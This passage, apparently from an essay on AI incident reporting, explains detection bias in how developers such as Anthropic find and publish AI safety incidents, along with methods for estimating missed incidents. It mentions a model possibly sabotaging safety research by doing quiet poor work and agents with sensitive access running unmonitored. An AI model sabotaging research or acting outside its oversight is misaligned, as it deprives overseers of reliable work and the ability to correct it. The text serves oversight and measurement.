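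The case also suggests that outside review can help regardless of the reviewer's authority. METR had not ordered a new search, but Anthropic found the missing incident while preparing files for METR. Similarly, a hospital might discover errors while assembling its records for an inspector who cannot punish it.

#### Incidents that nobody finds or publishes

Detection bias can make a weak safeguard look adequate when few incidents are known. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because weeks of use had brought no major incident. Such a record is good evidence against harm that everyone would notice, like the destruction of a customer's data. It is much weaker evidence that a model is not quietly doing poor work on safety research, which only good monitoring would reveal.

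An organisation must also be willing to publish what it finds. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses several embarrassing facts in Anthropic's August report, including a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. A developer that has published nothing similar may have had no such case, may have missed it, or may have kept it secret. A ranking by published incidents would place all three kinds of developer above Anthropic because Anthropic disclosed its case.

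#### Correcting for detection bias

A company can estimate how many incidents it misses by planting some and counting how many its staff find. If staff find 60 per cent of the planted incidents and 4.8 real ones a month, the true number of real incidents is about 8 a month (4.8 ÷ 0.6). Researchers who surveyed companies for both figures could compare careful and careless companies fairly, but they would have to trust the companies to plant incidents that are as hard to find as real ones.

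Another method estimates the total number of incidents from the overlap between two independent searches, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one team finds 30 incidents, a second finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40 per cent. If it also found 40 per cent of all incidents, the total is about 50. The two teams together found 38, so about 12 remain undiscovered.

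Anthropic's last search found all four known incidents, so it looks thorough by this method, but the searches were not independent. Staff already knew what the earlier incidents looked like when they designed the last search, and both times they used AI to recognise suspicious transcripts. If Claude tends to overlook a certain kind of misconduct, repeated searches with Claude would give consistent results and still miss it.
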